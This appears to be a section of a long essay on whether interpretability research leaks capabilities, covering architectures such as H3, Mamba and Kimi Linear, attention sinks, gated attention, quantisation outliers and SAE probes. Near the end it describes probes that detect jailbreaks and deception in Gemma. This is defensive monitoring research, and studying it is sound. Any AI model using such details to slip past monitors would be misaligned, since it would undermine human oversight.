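A 2023 forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented H3 and Hyena as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author thought that neither paper would hasten advanced AI much, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. But the example made the author take the risks of publishing more seriously.

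Lawrence Chan replied that designers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but as far as he knew, none of those had contributed to state-of-the-art models or held up at larger scale. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit more compute usually beat hand-built structure. Participants in the thread acknowledged exceptions, including attention itself and residual connections, which let information skip layers. Chan repeated the warning about rare but important papers, and did not think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction.

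### A harder recall test

Later that year, a comparison supported Chan's scepticism about H3 and Hyena. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models with the same data and infrastructure, and gave their transformers an up-to-date design. Against this stronger baseline, Hyena lost its earlier advantage. At about 360 million parameters, its perplexity on the Pile was 10.07, and the transformer's was 9.44.

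Arora and colleagues traced most of attention's advantage over convolution-based models to a small share of tokens. These tokens completed a pair of words seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training, such as a surname that had already followed the same first name. They made up 6.4 per cent of all tokens but accounted, on average, for 82 per cent of the gap. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

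This was surprising, because H3 and Hyena had passed the recall tests. Those tests were too easy because they required recalling only one item, at a fixed position, from a small vocabulary, while ordinary text involves many recalls at varying distances. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), in which the model might read "A 4 B 3 C 6" and then have to supply the numbers for C, A and B in turn. Attention solved it with activations 64 numbers wide at every text length they tried, up to 512 tokens. The convolution-based models needed activations whose width grew at least in proportion to the length of the text.

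To remedy this, the team put some attention back. A simple convolution model with three attention layers reached a perplexity of 8.59, better than the transformer's 9.44, using 18 per cent less computation. Restricting those three layers to tokens that had already occurred in the text gave 9.54, while applying them at random positions gave 12.94, so the attention was mainly useful for recall.

*Zoology* draws less on interpretability than H3 does. Arora and colleagues cite the induction-head work for the link between recall and in-context learning, but they found the weakness by sorting prediction errors, without tracing any circuits. They also note that research on associative recall dates back to 1969. Christopher Ré of Stanford co-wrote the H3, Hyena and *Zoology* papers, so for the first two years this influence came largely through one academic group.

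*Mamba* (2023) took another approach to the same problem. In H3 and earlier state space models, the matrices that update the state are the same for every token. Mamba makes parts of the update depend on the current token, so the model can store a name and skip the filler around it. On a selective copying test, this change raised accuracy from 56.4 to 99.8 per cent. Mamba's designers also trained a two-layer model on an induction task with sequences of 256 tokens, and it still solved the task perfectly on sequences of about a million. However, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges, because it builds up information one step at a time.

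### Linear attention in large models

The designs that eventually spread to very large models descend mainly from linear attention, which is also the source of H3's multiplications. Linear attention replaces the growing KV cache with a memory matrix W. For each token, it adds the product of the value v and the key k to W, and it reads the memory by multiplying W by a query. W stays the same size, but old entries interfere with new ones. *KVBuffer* (2026), a paper on running these models efficiently, notes that basic linear attention is worse than ordinary attention at retrieving information from long texts. It names Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear as hybrids that balance quality and efficiency well by keeping some ordinary attention layers.

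Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, give the fullest account of such a hybrid. Moonshot AI is a Chinese developer, and its model has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. Three of every four attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), and the fourth uses ordinary full attention in a memory-saving form. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) writes out the KDA update, which has three steps:

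1. Fade the memory: W′ = W·Diag(α), with a separate rate in α for each feature of the key.
2. Look up what the faded memory returns for the new key: v̂ = W′k.
3. Correct the error: W = W′ + β(v − v̂)kᵀ, where β sets the size of the correction.

If the memory already returns the right value, the third step changes nothing. KDA extends Gated DeltaNet, which uses a single fading rate for the whole memory. With separate rates, KDA can keep some features while discarding others.

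Zhang and colleagues trained Kimi Linear and a full-attention model of the same size on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The first four rows below are benchmark scores, where higher is better.

| Measure | Full attention | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Average over long-text benchmarks | 52.2 | 54.5 |
| LongBench v2 (one of those benchmarks) | 36.1 | 35.0 |
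| KV cache | 100% | as little as 25% |
| Time per output token after 1 million tokens | 11.48 ms | 1.84 ms |

The design saves memory because three-quarters of the layers no longer store anything for each token. In Moonshot's later K3 model, each KDA head keeps one 128-by-128 matrix, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary attention head with keys and values of length 128 stores 256 numbers per token, so its stored data outgrows that matrix after 64 tokens and is more than 15,000 times as large after a million.

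The speed advantage grows with the length of the text. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026), which cites the million-token timings in the table, gives a speed-up of more than six times at that length. The code repository for Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* gives a speed-up of about four times at 128,000 tokens. When the model is reading a prompt of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, it is about as fast as full attention. The gain is therefore largest for developers whose customers load whole codebases into a model or run agents for hours, and small for ordinary chat.

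### The leading open-weight models of 2026

Moonshot AI then used KDA in a far larger model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, and released its weights in July 2026. Kimi (2026), the company's announcement, names KDA as one of two architectural updates underlying the model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers, the latter with an added gate discussed in the next section. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes K3 as well ahead of every other open-weight model at its release.

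In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November 2026, keeping all 69 KDA layers. In the other 24, a learned component now selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token to attend to. Raschka also lists KDA among the components of GLM-5.3-Flash, which comes from another developer. Moonshot had published the KDA design along with its code and trained weights, so this transfer between competitors came from openly shared capability research.

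Moonshot reports that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this figure combines the effects of KDA, changes to the connections between layers, a sparser design elsewhere in the network, and better data and training recipes, so it does not show how much KDA contributed on its own.

### Did an interpretability advance persist with scaling?

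Hybrids that replace most of their attention have persisted with scaling. Moonshot went from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters in nine months and kept the same kind of layer in nearly the same proportion. The case study's prediction that this type of architecture would not become the state of the art has failed, at least for open-weight models. (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models.)

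Chan's verdict covered only advances that came from interpretability, and most of KDA has other documented origins. The error-correcting step is the classical delta rule, which Zhang and colleagues derive from a standard optimisation method. They explain the separate fading rates partly by analogy with a common way of encoding word order, which rotates different features at different speeds. Much of their engineering went into making the updates run quickly on graphics chips.

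The ratio of KDA layers to full-attention layers came from trial and error. *Kimi Linear* compares several ratios in ablations on small models. Three KDA layers for each full-attention layer gave a perplexity of 5.65, against 5.66 for one to one, 5.70 for seven to one and 5.82 for fifteen to one. Full attention alone gave 5.77. Adding attention layers to a model that uses less compute also predates H3, as it had already been tried with Gated State Spaces.

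Two parts of the Kimi Linear work have some connection with induction heads. One is a set of short convolutions, which mix each token's keys, queries and values with those of the few tokens before it. For the keys, this is close to smearing. Removing the convolutions raised perplexity from 5.65 to 5.70, so they help a little. But Zhang and colleagues present them as a common way to capture local patterns, and short convolutions are much older than research on transformers, so the resemblance does not show that anyone took the idea from Anthropic.

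Circuit findings are also connected to new architectures through testing. The history of one test, MQAR, includes H3 and the paper on induction heads. Zhang and colleagues ran KDA on MQAR and two similar tasks. KDA learned MQAR much faster than Gated DeltaNet did, and Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba, failed all three tasks in their setup. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that MQAR scores track how well a model handles real language. A test like this lets a developer reject a weak design before paying for a large training run.

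Interpretability therefore probably helped researchers to concentrate on recall sooner, though they would very likely have done so without it. Recall tasks were decades old, *Zoology* found the weakness without looking inside the models, and any developer who trained a state space model at scale would have seen it do worse than a transformer. Nobody has measured how much time the induction-head paper saved, and the ratio tests suggest that ordinary experiments would have led Moonshot to much the same model.

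Chan's verdict still holds for H3 and Hyena, neither of which is used as a layer in K3 or K3.1 Pro. It is too strong if it means that interpretability had no influence on any state-of-the-art model. A way of testing designs reached a competitor through several academic papers, more than three years after Anthropic's paper. By the definition used here, that is a small amount of capability leakage.

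### When designers put interpretability first

Hobbhahn and Chan also described a more direct route, in which an attempt to make a network easier to understand makes it more capable. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers reported the opposite effect in weight-sparse transformers. They trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. This made it much easier to isolate the circuit behind a simple task and explain each part of it, but it also made the models less capable, and the researchers had to use larger models to recover some of the loss.

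H3 avoided this penalty because Fu and colleagues were not trying to make it interpretable. They used a finding about ordinary transformers to improve a kind of model that needs less compute. A competitor who copied OpenAI's sparse design would get a weaker model for the same compute, and would gain only if customers would pay for explanations, as the lenders in Amodei's mortgage example might.

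## Attention studies and the cost of training and running models

The 24 full-attention layers in Kimi K3 contain a small gate that can switch off an attention head's output. Researchers at Alibaba published a detailed study of that gate in 2025. They explained its success partly by drawing on research into two oddities of trained transformers, attention sinks and extremely large activations. Most researchers who studied these oddities wanted to make models cheaper to run. Their work has changed commercial models more visibly than the discovery of induction heads did, but people disagree about whether it is interpretability research.

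### Why attention sinks form

An attention head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function. If sᵢⱼ is the score for token j at position i, the weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

where the sum runs over every token up to position i. The weights are always positive and always sum to one, so a head cannot give zero weight to everything. This is a problem for a specialised head. An induction head, for example, has nothing to copy when the current token is new to the text.

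Suppose 1,000 tokens are in view and none is relevant. If they all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds an average of 1,000 unrelated tokens to the current position. If the first token scores 10 and the rest score 0, the first token gets about 96 per cent of the weight. As long as its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, so this token, called a sink, effectively turns the head off. When a relevant token appears with a score of 15, it takes over 99 per cent of the weight and the head works normally.

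Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) found this pattern in BERT, an older language model, in *Quantizable Transformers*. One attention head put almost all its weight on separator tokens, full stops and commas, and the value vectors of those tokens were small. In models that generate text, the token that receives this weight is usually the first, because every later position can attend to it. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. To test whether the meaning of the first tokens mattered, they replaced the first four with line breaks, and the model still gave the line breaks heavy weight.

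### Keeping the sink in memory

A simple way to save memory in a long conversation is to keep only the most recent tokens in the KV cache, but this fails as soon as the first tokens are dropped. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a 65,000-token book. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

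The collapse follows from the softmax formula. In the example above, removing the sink raises the 999 irrelevant tokens' combined share of the attention weight from about 4 per cent to 100 per cent, so the head adds noise at every position.

StreamingLLM, the method the team built on this finding, keeps four sink tokens and a moving window of recent ones. It needs no retraining and ran stably on texts of up to 4 million tokens. It was up to 22.2 times as fast as the baseline, which recomputes the whole window for every new token and gives nearly the same perplexity. That is a capability gain in the sense of equal performance in less time, but it does not lengthen the model's memory, because the model can no longer use text that has left the window.

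The team also trained small models (160 million parameters) with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text. These models needed only that token to stay stable, whereas an ordinary model needed several. Designers could therefore provide a sink token instead of relying on whichever token came first.

### Letting a head attend to nothing

Evan Miller had proposed a different remedy in 2023, which was to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that the weights could sum to less than one. OpenAI used a learned version of this in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight models it released in August 2025:

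aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)).

Training sets b separately for each head. If b is 10 and all 1,000 tokens score 0, the tokens share about 4 per cent of the weight and the rest goes to no token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the bias as similar to off-by-one attention (Miller's proposal) and attention sinks, and cites work on both. This is good evidence that a leading developer knew the research and used the same idea, but describing the bias as "similar to" earlier work doesn't show where the design came from.

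*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b sends 34 to 48 per cent of its attention to the bias term. OpenAI's description of the architecture does not quantify how much this improves performance, and other developers have reached different conclusions about whether it helps. Xiaomi copied the bias in its open-weight model MiMo-V2-Flash. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that it "dramatically" improved models in which many layers see only a short window of text, making them as good as or better than models with full attention throughout. But *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a test of the same mechanism showed no clear or consistent improvement. Some heads still used the first token as a sink, and MiniMax left the bias out.

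The difference may come from the size of the attention window. Half of the gpt-oss layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, so the first token soon leaves the window and cannot serve as a sink. A learned bias serves as the sink instead. Where the first token stays in the window, the model already has a sink and gains less from a second one.

### Outliers and low-precision arithmetic

Developers also save money by storing numbers with fewer bits, which they call quantisation. Models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit integers take half the memory. The simplest conversion scales a group of numbers so that the largest becomes 127:

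q = round(127·x / max|x|).

A single very large activation can make 8-bit rounding too coarse for the others. If most activations lie between −1 and 1 but one is 100, the rounding steps are about 0.79 apart, so every ordinary value is rounded to −0.79, 0 or 0.79.

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) investigated why 8-bit conversion failed in large models. They found that at 6.7 billion parameters, unusually large activation values occurred in every layer. A sequence of text produced about 150,000 of these values, but they fell in only six of the thousands of entries in each activation vector. Setting those six entries to zero worsened perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, while removing the same number of random entries worsened it by about 0.1 per cent.

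The team therefore kept the outlier entries in 16 bits and converted the other 99.9 per cent of values to 8 bits. A model with 13 billion parameters had a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision, 19.08 with the simple conversion and 12.45 with the new method. The method halved memory use and allowed a model with 175 billion parameters to run on one server with consumer graphics cards. Dettmers and colleagues write that insights from studying the outliers were "critical" to developing the method, so this case meets the most direct standard of causation.

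Mixing two kinds of arithmetic is slow, however, and *Rotated Runtime Smooth* (2024) notes that the method can run more slowly than plain 16-bit inference. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, used another property of the outliers to avoid the mixture. Outliers stay in the same entries from one token to the next, so an engineer can divide each of those entries by a fixed factor in advance and multiply the matching weights by the same factor:

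Y = XW = (X·diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s)·W).

The output Y does not change, but the activations become easier to quantise and the weights only slightly harder. All the heavy multiplications can then run in 8 bits. SmoothQuant ran up to 1.56 times as fast as 16-bit inference and used half the memory, with almost no loss of accuracy. Outliers remain an obstacle at 4 bits, where newer methods also rotate the activations to spread each outlier over many entries. *SmoothRot* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) combined scaling with rotation and narrowed the remaining gap to 16-bit performance by about 10 to 30 per cent.

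These methods accommodate outliers after training. Bondarenko and his co-authors at Qualcomm, a chip company, asked why they appear and traced many of them to heads that were adding nothing to the current position:

1. To add almost nothing, a head puts nearly all its weight on an uninformative token, which requires a very large difference in scores.
2. A normalisation step shrinks large numbers on their way into the attention layer, so the layer before has to produce enormous ones.
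3. Softmax weights never reach exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart and the outliers keep growing.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later described the connection in larger models. The researchers found that a few activations were as much as 100,000 times the size of others, and that attention concentrated on the tokens where these occurred.

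Bondarenko and colleagues proposed two changes to the architecture. One clips the softmax so that it can output exact zeros. In BERT, this left perplexity at 4.55 after conversion to 8 bits, compared with 1,294 for the ordinary model, and slightly improved it before conversion. The other adds a gate to each head's output, which the model can close without creating an attention sink. But the main language models in these experiments had only about 110 to 125 million parameters, and the team was mainly interested in quantisation, so the experiments did not show how much a gate would help a far larger model at full precision.

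### Gated attention

Two years later, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates at a much larger scale. Most of the team worked on Alibaba's Qwen models. Their preferred gate multiplies the output of each attention head, Y, by a number between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW_θ).

X is the activation entering the layer, and training sets the matrix W_θ. Because the gate depends on X, a head's gate can be open at one position and closed at the next. The team compared more than 30 variants. Most of the comparison used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token (here, 2.54 billion of 15 billion). That model was trained on 400 billion tokens. The team also trained ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The table shows results for the 15-billion-parameter model.

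| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on the first token | Typical largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate value for every number in a head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One value per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Same values for all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Applied to the value vectors, before attention | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Fixed after training, ignoring the text | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |

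The best gate also raised the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 58.8 to 60.8. The gate added 201 million parameters, but adding as many through extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The version with one gate value per head added 1.6 million parameters. Gating increased running time by less than 2 per cent.

The drop in perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 is equivalent to about 66 per cent more training compute under the rough conversion used for H3, with Kaplan's exponent and no floor. The gain was much smaller in the longest run, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 6.130 with the gate and 6.180 without it after 3.5 trillion tokens. That difference is equivalent to about 9 per cent more compute. This comparison was stricter because the team made other layers narrower to keep the number of parameters equal.

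Gating also made training more stable, nearly eliminating the sudden jumps in loss that sometimes occur in large training runs. In a deeper model, raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) made the ungated version fail, while the gated version trained normally and slightly improved. The gate helped with long texts, but only beyond the length used in training. At 32,000 tokens, the two versions scored almost the same on RULER, a long-text benchmark. After the team extended both models' context windows to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7.

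Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the lower loss to placing a gate between two matrix multiplications. In standard attention, only a weighted average separates these multiplications, so for each head they amount to a single, limited matrix. The gate lets the layer compute functions that one matrix cannot. Removing sinks was probably not the main reason for the lower loss, because using the same gate values for all heads left 30 per cent of attention on the first token yet achieved 85 per cent of the full improvement in perplexity. The team suspects that the absence of sinks explains the advantage on stretched texts, and that smaller activations explain the stability.

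Qiu and colleagues set out to measure the effect of gates, which had been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and used attention sinks to help explain the results. They name the Qualcomm paper as the closest earlier work. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, credits the Qualcomm paper with introducing gated attention. Sink research contributed an early version of the gate and part of the explanation, but the Qwen team might well have tested gates without it.

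Theory has since brought the two remedies together. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the gpt-oss bias is itself a gate. If Z is the ordinary softmax denominator, adding exp(b) to it multiplies every weight by

Z / (Z + exp(b)) = σ(ln Z − b),

so the head closes when no token scores highly. Experiments in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) point the same way. Gates that responded to the current activation eliminated sinks, but gates that depended only on position or on the identity of the token did not. This suggests that an ungated model uses its sinks as a substitute for a gate.

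Alibaba adopted the design quickly. The conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that Qwen3-Next uses the gate, and Alibaba Cloud says it helps eliminate attention sinks and massive activations. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), Alibaba combined gated attention with linear-attention layers in its models from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. Other developers also use output gates. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a gate with one value per attention head, *Motif 3* (2026) describes a gate with a separate value for every number in the output, and Moonshot put gates in K3.

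The published effects are less certain to carry over to all these models. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the reduction in sinks in models with about a million parameters, which may be too small. They also note that Moonshot reports K3's benchmark scores at a million tokens, but not how much attention its sinks receive.

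### Retrieval heads and the memory they need

StreamingLLM discards the middle of a long text for every attention head. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, showed why this damages recall. They hid a sentence, such as a tip about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long, unrelated document and asked the model about it. They then gave each head a retrieval score, the share of the answer's tokens that the head was attending to most strongly when the model copied them. In every model family they examined, fewer than about 5 per cent of heads scored above 0.1.

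Wu and colleagues then disabled heads to test causation. Every model found less than half of the hidden information with the 50 highest-scoring heads switched off, while switching off 50 random heads did much less harm. A model without its retrieval heads still wrote fluently but made up an answer. They suggested that developers could save memory by discarding most of what the other heads store.

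Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, built such a system. They left the model's parameters unchanged and gave each key-value head a trainable number α between 0 and 1:

output = α·(full attention) + (1 − α)·(sinks and recent tokens only).

Training pushed each head's α towards zero but penalised any change in the model's activations while it recalled ten passwords hidden in a long text. Heads that kept a high α store the full text, while the others store only attention sinks and recent tokens, as in StreamingLLM.

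The saving is easy to calculate for a model such as Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer. Each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers for every token, at 2 bytes per number:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token.

A text of 131,072 tokens then takes 16 GiB of cache. If half the heads keep every token and the other half keep only 64 sink tokens and 256 recent ones, the first half need 8 GiB and the second half 20 MiB, for a total of just over 8 GiB. At about a million tokens, the full cache would take 137 GB, more than an 80 GB graphics processor can hold.

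In tests on Llama-3-8B, DuoAttention kept the full text for half the heads, reduced memory use by up to 1.67 times and generated text up to 1.50 times as fast. On Llama-2-7B, which has more key-value heads, it kept the full text for a quarter of the heads, reduced memory use by up to 2.55 times and generated text up to 2.18 times as fast. Memory use did not fall by the full two and four times partly because the models' parameters also take up memory.

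DuoAttention also beat simpler ways of shrinking the cache. When each method kept half the cache of Llama-3-70B, DuoAttention scored 47.1 per cent on a programming benchmark, compared with 47.9 per cent for the full model. Two methods that discard apparently unimportant tokens scored 32.1 and 36.1 per cent, and StreamingLLM scored 5.6 per cent.

The designers learned from the interpretability finding that only some heads need the full text, but the finding did not give them the best way to identify those heads. The retrieval score relies on attention patterns, which identified these heads less accurately than measuring how the output changed when a head lost access to older tokens.

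### What counts as interpretability

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) uses the attention studies to answer the complaint that interpretability has produced no major innovations. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, wrote the essay for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. He argues that sustained study of outliers and attention sinks has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". He concedes that this analysis was often ad hoc and guided by intuition, but says "it is still interpretability work". He thinks a definition of the field that excludes the step from analysis to improvement is too narrow.

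A sceptic can reply that interpretability researchers are taking credit for other people's work. The LLM.int8(), SmoothQuant, StreamingLLM and Qualcomm teams were trying to cut the cost of running models. They plotted activations, counted large values and looked at attention weights, all without SAEs or circuit tracing. The engineering fixes were already in use by the time researchers studied sinks as a circuit. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting components, and found that models lacking any one of them still form sinks. That may help future designers, but it came too late to have led to the gpt-oss bias or Qwen's gate.

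The reply is right about the tools but separates the two groups of people too sharply. Bondarenko and colleagues built on a 2019 study of BERT's attention by Clark and others, which was presented at a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks. That study had already interpreted heavy attention to separator tokens as a way for an attention head to do nothing. Wu and colleagues call the discovery of retrieval heads a step forward for mechanistic interpretability and say that induction heads inspired it. Guangxuan Xiao, one of Wu's co-authors, is also the first author of the papers on SmoothQuant, StreamingLLM and DuoAttention.

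But Potts defines interpretability too broadly when he adds that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. That would count almost any careful experiment as interpretability, including a comparison of 30 gates by their perplexity. A narrower definition, based on explaining behaviour from internal workings, includes the discovery that a few entries ruin 8-bit conversion, but not choosing a gate because it scored best.

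| Work | Explains behaviour from internal workings | Uses SAEs or circuit tracing | Presented as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers and 8-bit inference | Yes | No | No |
| Attention sinks and StreamingLLM | Yes | No | No |
| Gated attention | In part | No | No |
| Retrieval heads | Yes | In part | No |
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Judged by the first column, interpretability has clearly given competing developers new capabilities. They can run models in half the memory, and several have adopted gates or learned sinks that this research helped to explain. Judged by the second, the gains so far are small and mostly indirect. The third column matters most for capability leakage, which concerns work shared for safety reasons. The attention studies offered lower costs, longer texts or fewer false answers, and their authors published them for people to use, so a safety team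 would not have stopped any of this by keeping all its own findings secret.

The attention studies are a poor guide to how often developers will exploit safety research. LLM.int8(), for example, was meant to solve a developer's problem, and such research naturally finds users. Yet the studies do weaken one argument for expecting developers to gain little from safety research, which is that engineers improve models by trial and error and gain nothing from looking inside. Dettmers and colleagues looked inside because 8-bit conversion had failed, and they learned which numbers to keep at higher precision. Safety researchers' tools could be equally useful to a competitor if those tools can locate faults that simpler measurements miss.

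## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

This section examines SAEs because safety researchers spent years developing them and several teams have released trained ones. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares public collections for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families. A competitor can download these or use a published recipe to train SAEs on its own model. It gains a capability only if the SAE does some job better or more cheaply than the methods it already has, such as linear probes, text search, or an engineer reading through the data.

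### How much of a model an SAE captures

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4. OpenAI trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a single layer five-sixths of the way through the model. When the SAE's reconstructed activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with one-tenth of the compute.

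The same reconstruction scored 98.2 per cent on the usual measure, which is the share of the damage from setting the activations to zero that the SAE avoids. But zeroing a layer damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose the loss is 2.0 with real activations and 14 with zeroed ones. A score of 98.2 per cent then means a loss of about 2.22 with the reconstruction. With Kaplan's exponent and no floor on the loss, that increase is equivalent to losing almost seven-eighths of the training compute.

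Those losses are invented, but the team's own figure of nine-tenths was slightly worse. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) adds that fully mapping a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. Larger language models also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

Later work has not removed the problem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy statement from December 2025, describes the error as significant, with "no signs of going away". Larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones missed, so the error is not just noise. A low error can also mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what a good SAE should find. In the conference version, three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71 per cent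 of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

The lost compute itself need not matter much to a competitor, who would normally use the SAE to read activations and leave the model intact. But the SAE's error means that its list of features leaves out some information, and whether that matters depends on the task.

### A contest on 113 tasks

Activations are often used for classification, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 such tasks. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, and recorded the activation at the last token.

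The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on that activation, ranging from logistic regression (the linear probe described earlier) to a small neural network. The SAE probe was also a logistic regression, but its inputs were the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

For each task, the team chose a method as an engineer would, by picking whichever did best on validation data, and then scored it on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the results. Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best would have overstated their performance, because the best of many attempts is partly lucky. The score was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

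With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding a method to choose from can lower performance because the method that does best on validation data may do worse on test data. The team had expected SAEs to help more when data was poor, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

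They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French translations, because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a sample of their tasks, then improved the baseline in a comparable way by using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

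| SAE probe | Baseline | Tasks on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Highest value in the text | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token, or learned attention over the text | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent advantage disappeared once the baseline could use the whole text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as part of a pattern in which promising results for SAEs vanished when the team looked hard for a strong alternative. The team also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing.

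### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety task. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, which included jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts sounded harmful but were not, such as one that contained a harmful-sounding text but asked only for synonyms of its key words.

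The team predicted that SAE probes would handle unfamiliar prompts better than ordinary linear probes, because a probe built on a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn irrelevant quirks, but the SAE probes did worse. An ordinary linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training set and did well on similar data, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

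The SAEs were trained mostly on web text, so the researchers retrained them on chat data in case that had caused the gap. This closed only about half the gap for the single-feature probes. They then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. The AUC of these probes was lower than that of probes on the real activations, by about 0.001 on the training data and 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had therefore discarded information that the probe needed to generalise.

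The two studies are not fully independent, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But Smith and colleagues cite other groups with similar results. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, and SAEs also did worse than simpler methods on AxBench, a benchmark that covers steering. In at least one partial exception, SAEs seem to be better at detecting personal information across several languages, though they do worse on English text alone.

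### Why a direct probe usually wins

A linear probe computes w·x, and training can point w in any direction. An SAE probe can combine only a few directions, which were fixed before the task was chosen. If no combination of them matches the concept, the probe can only approximate it.

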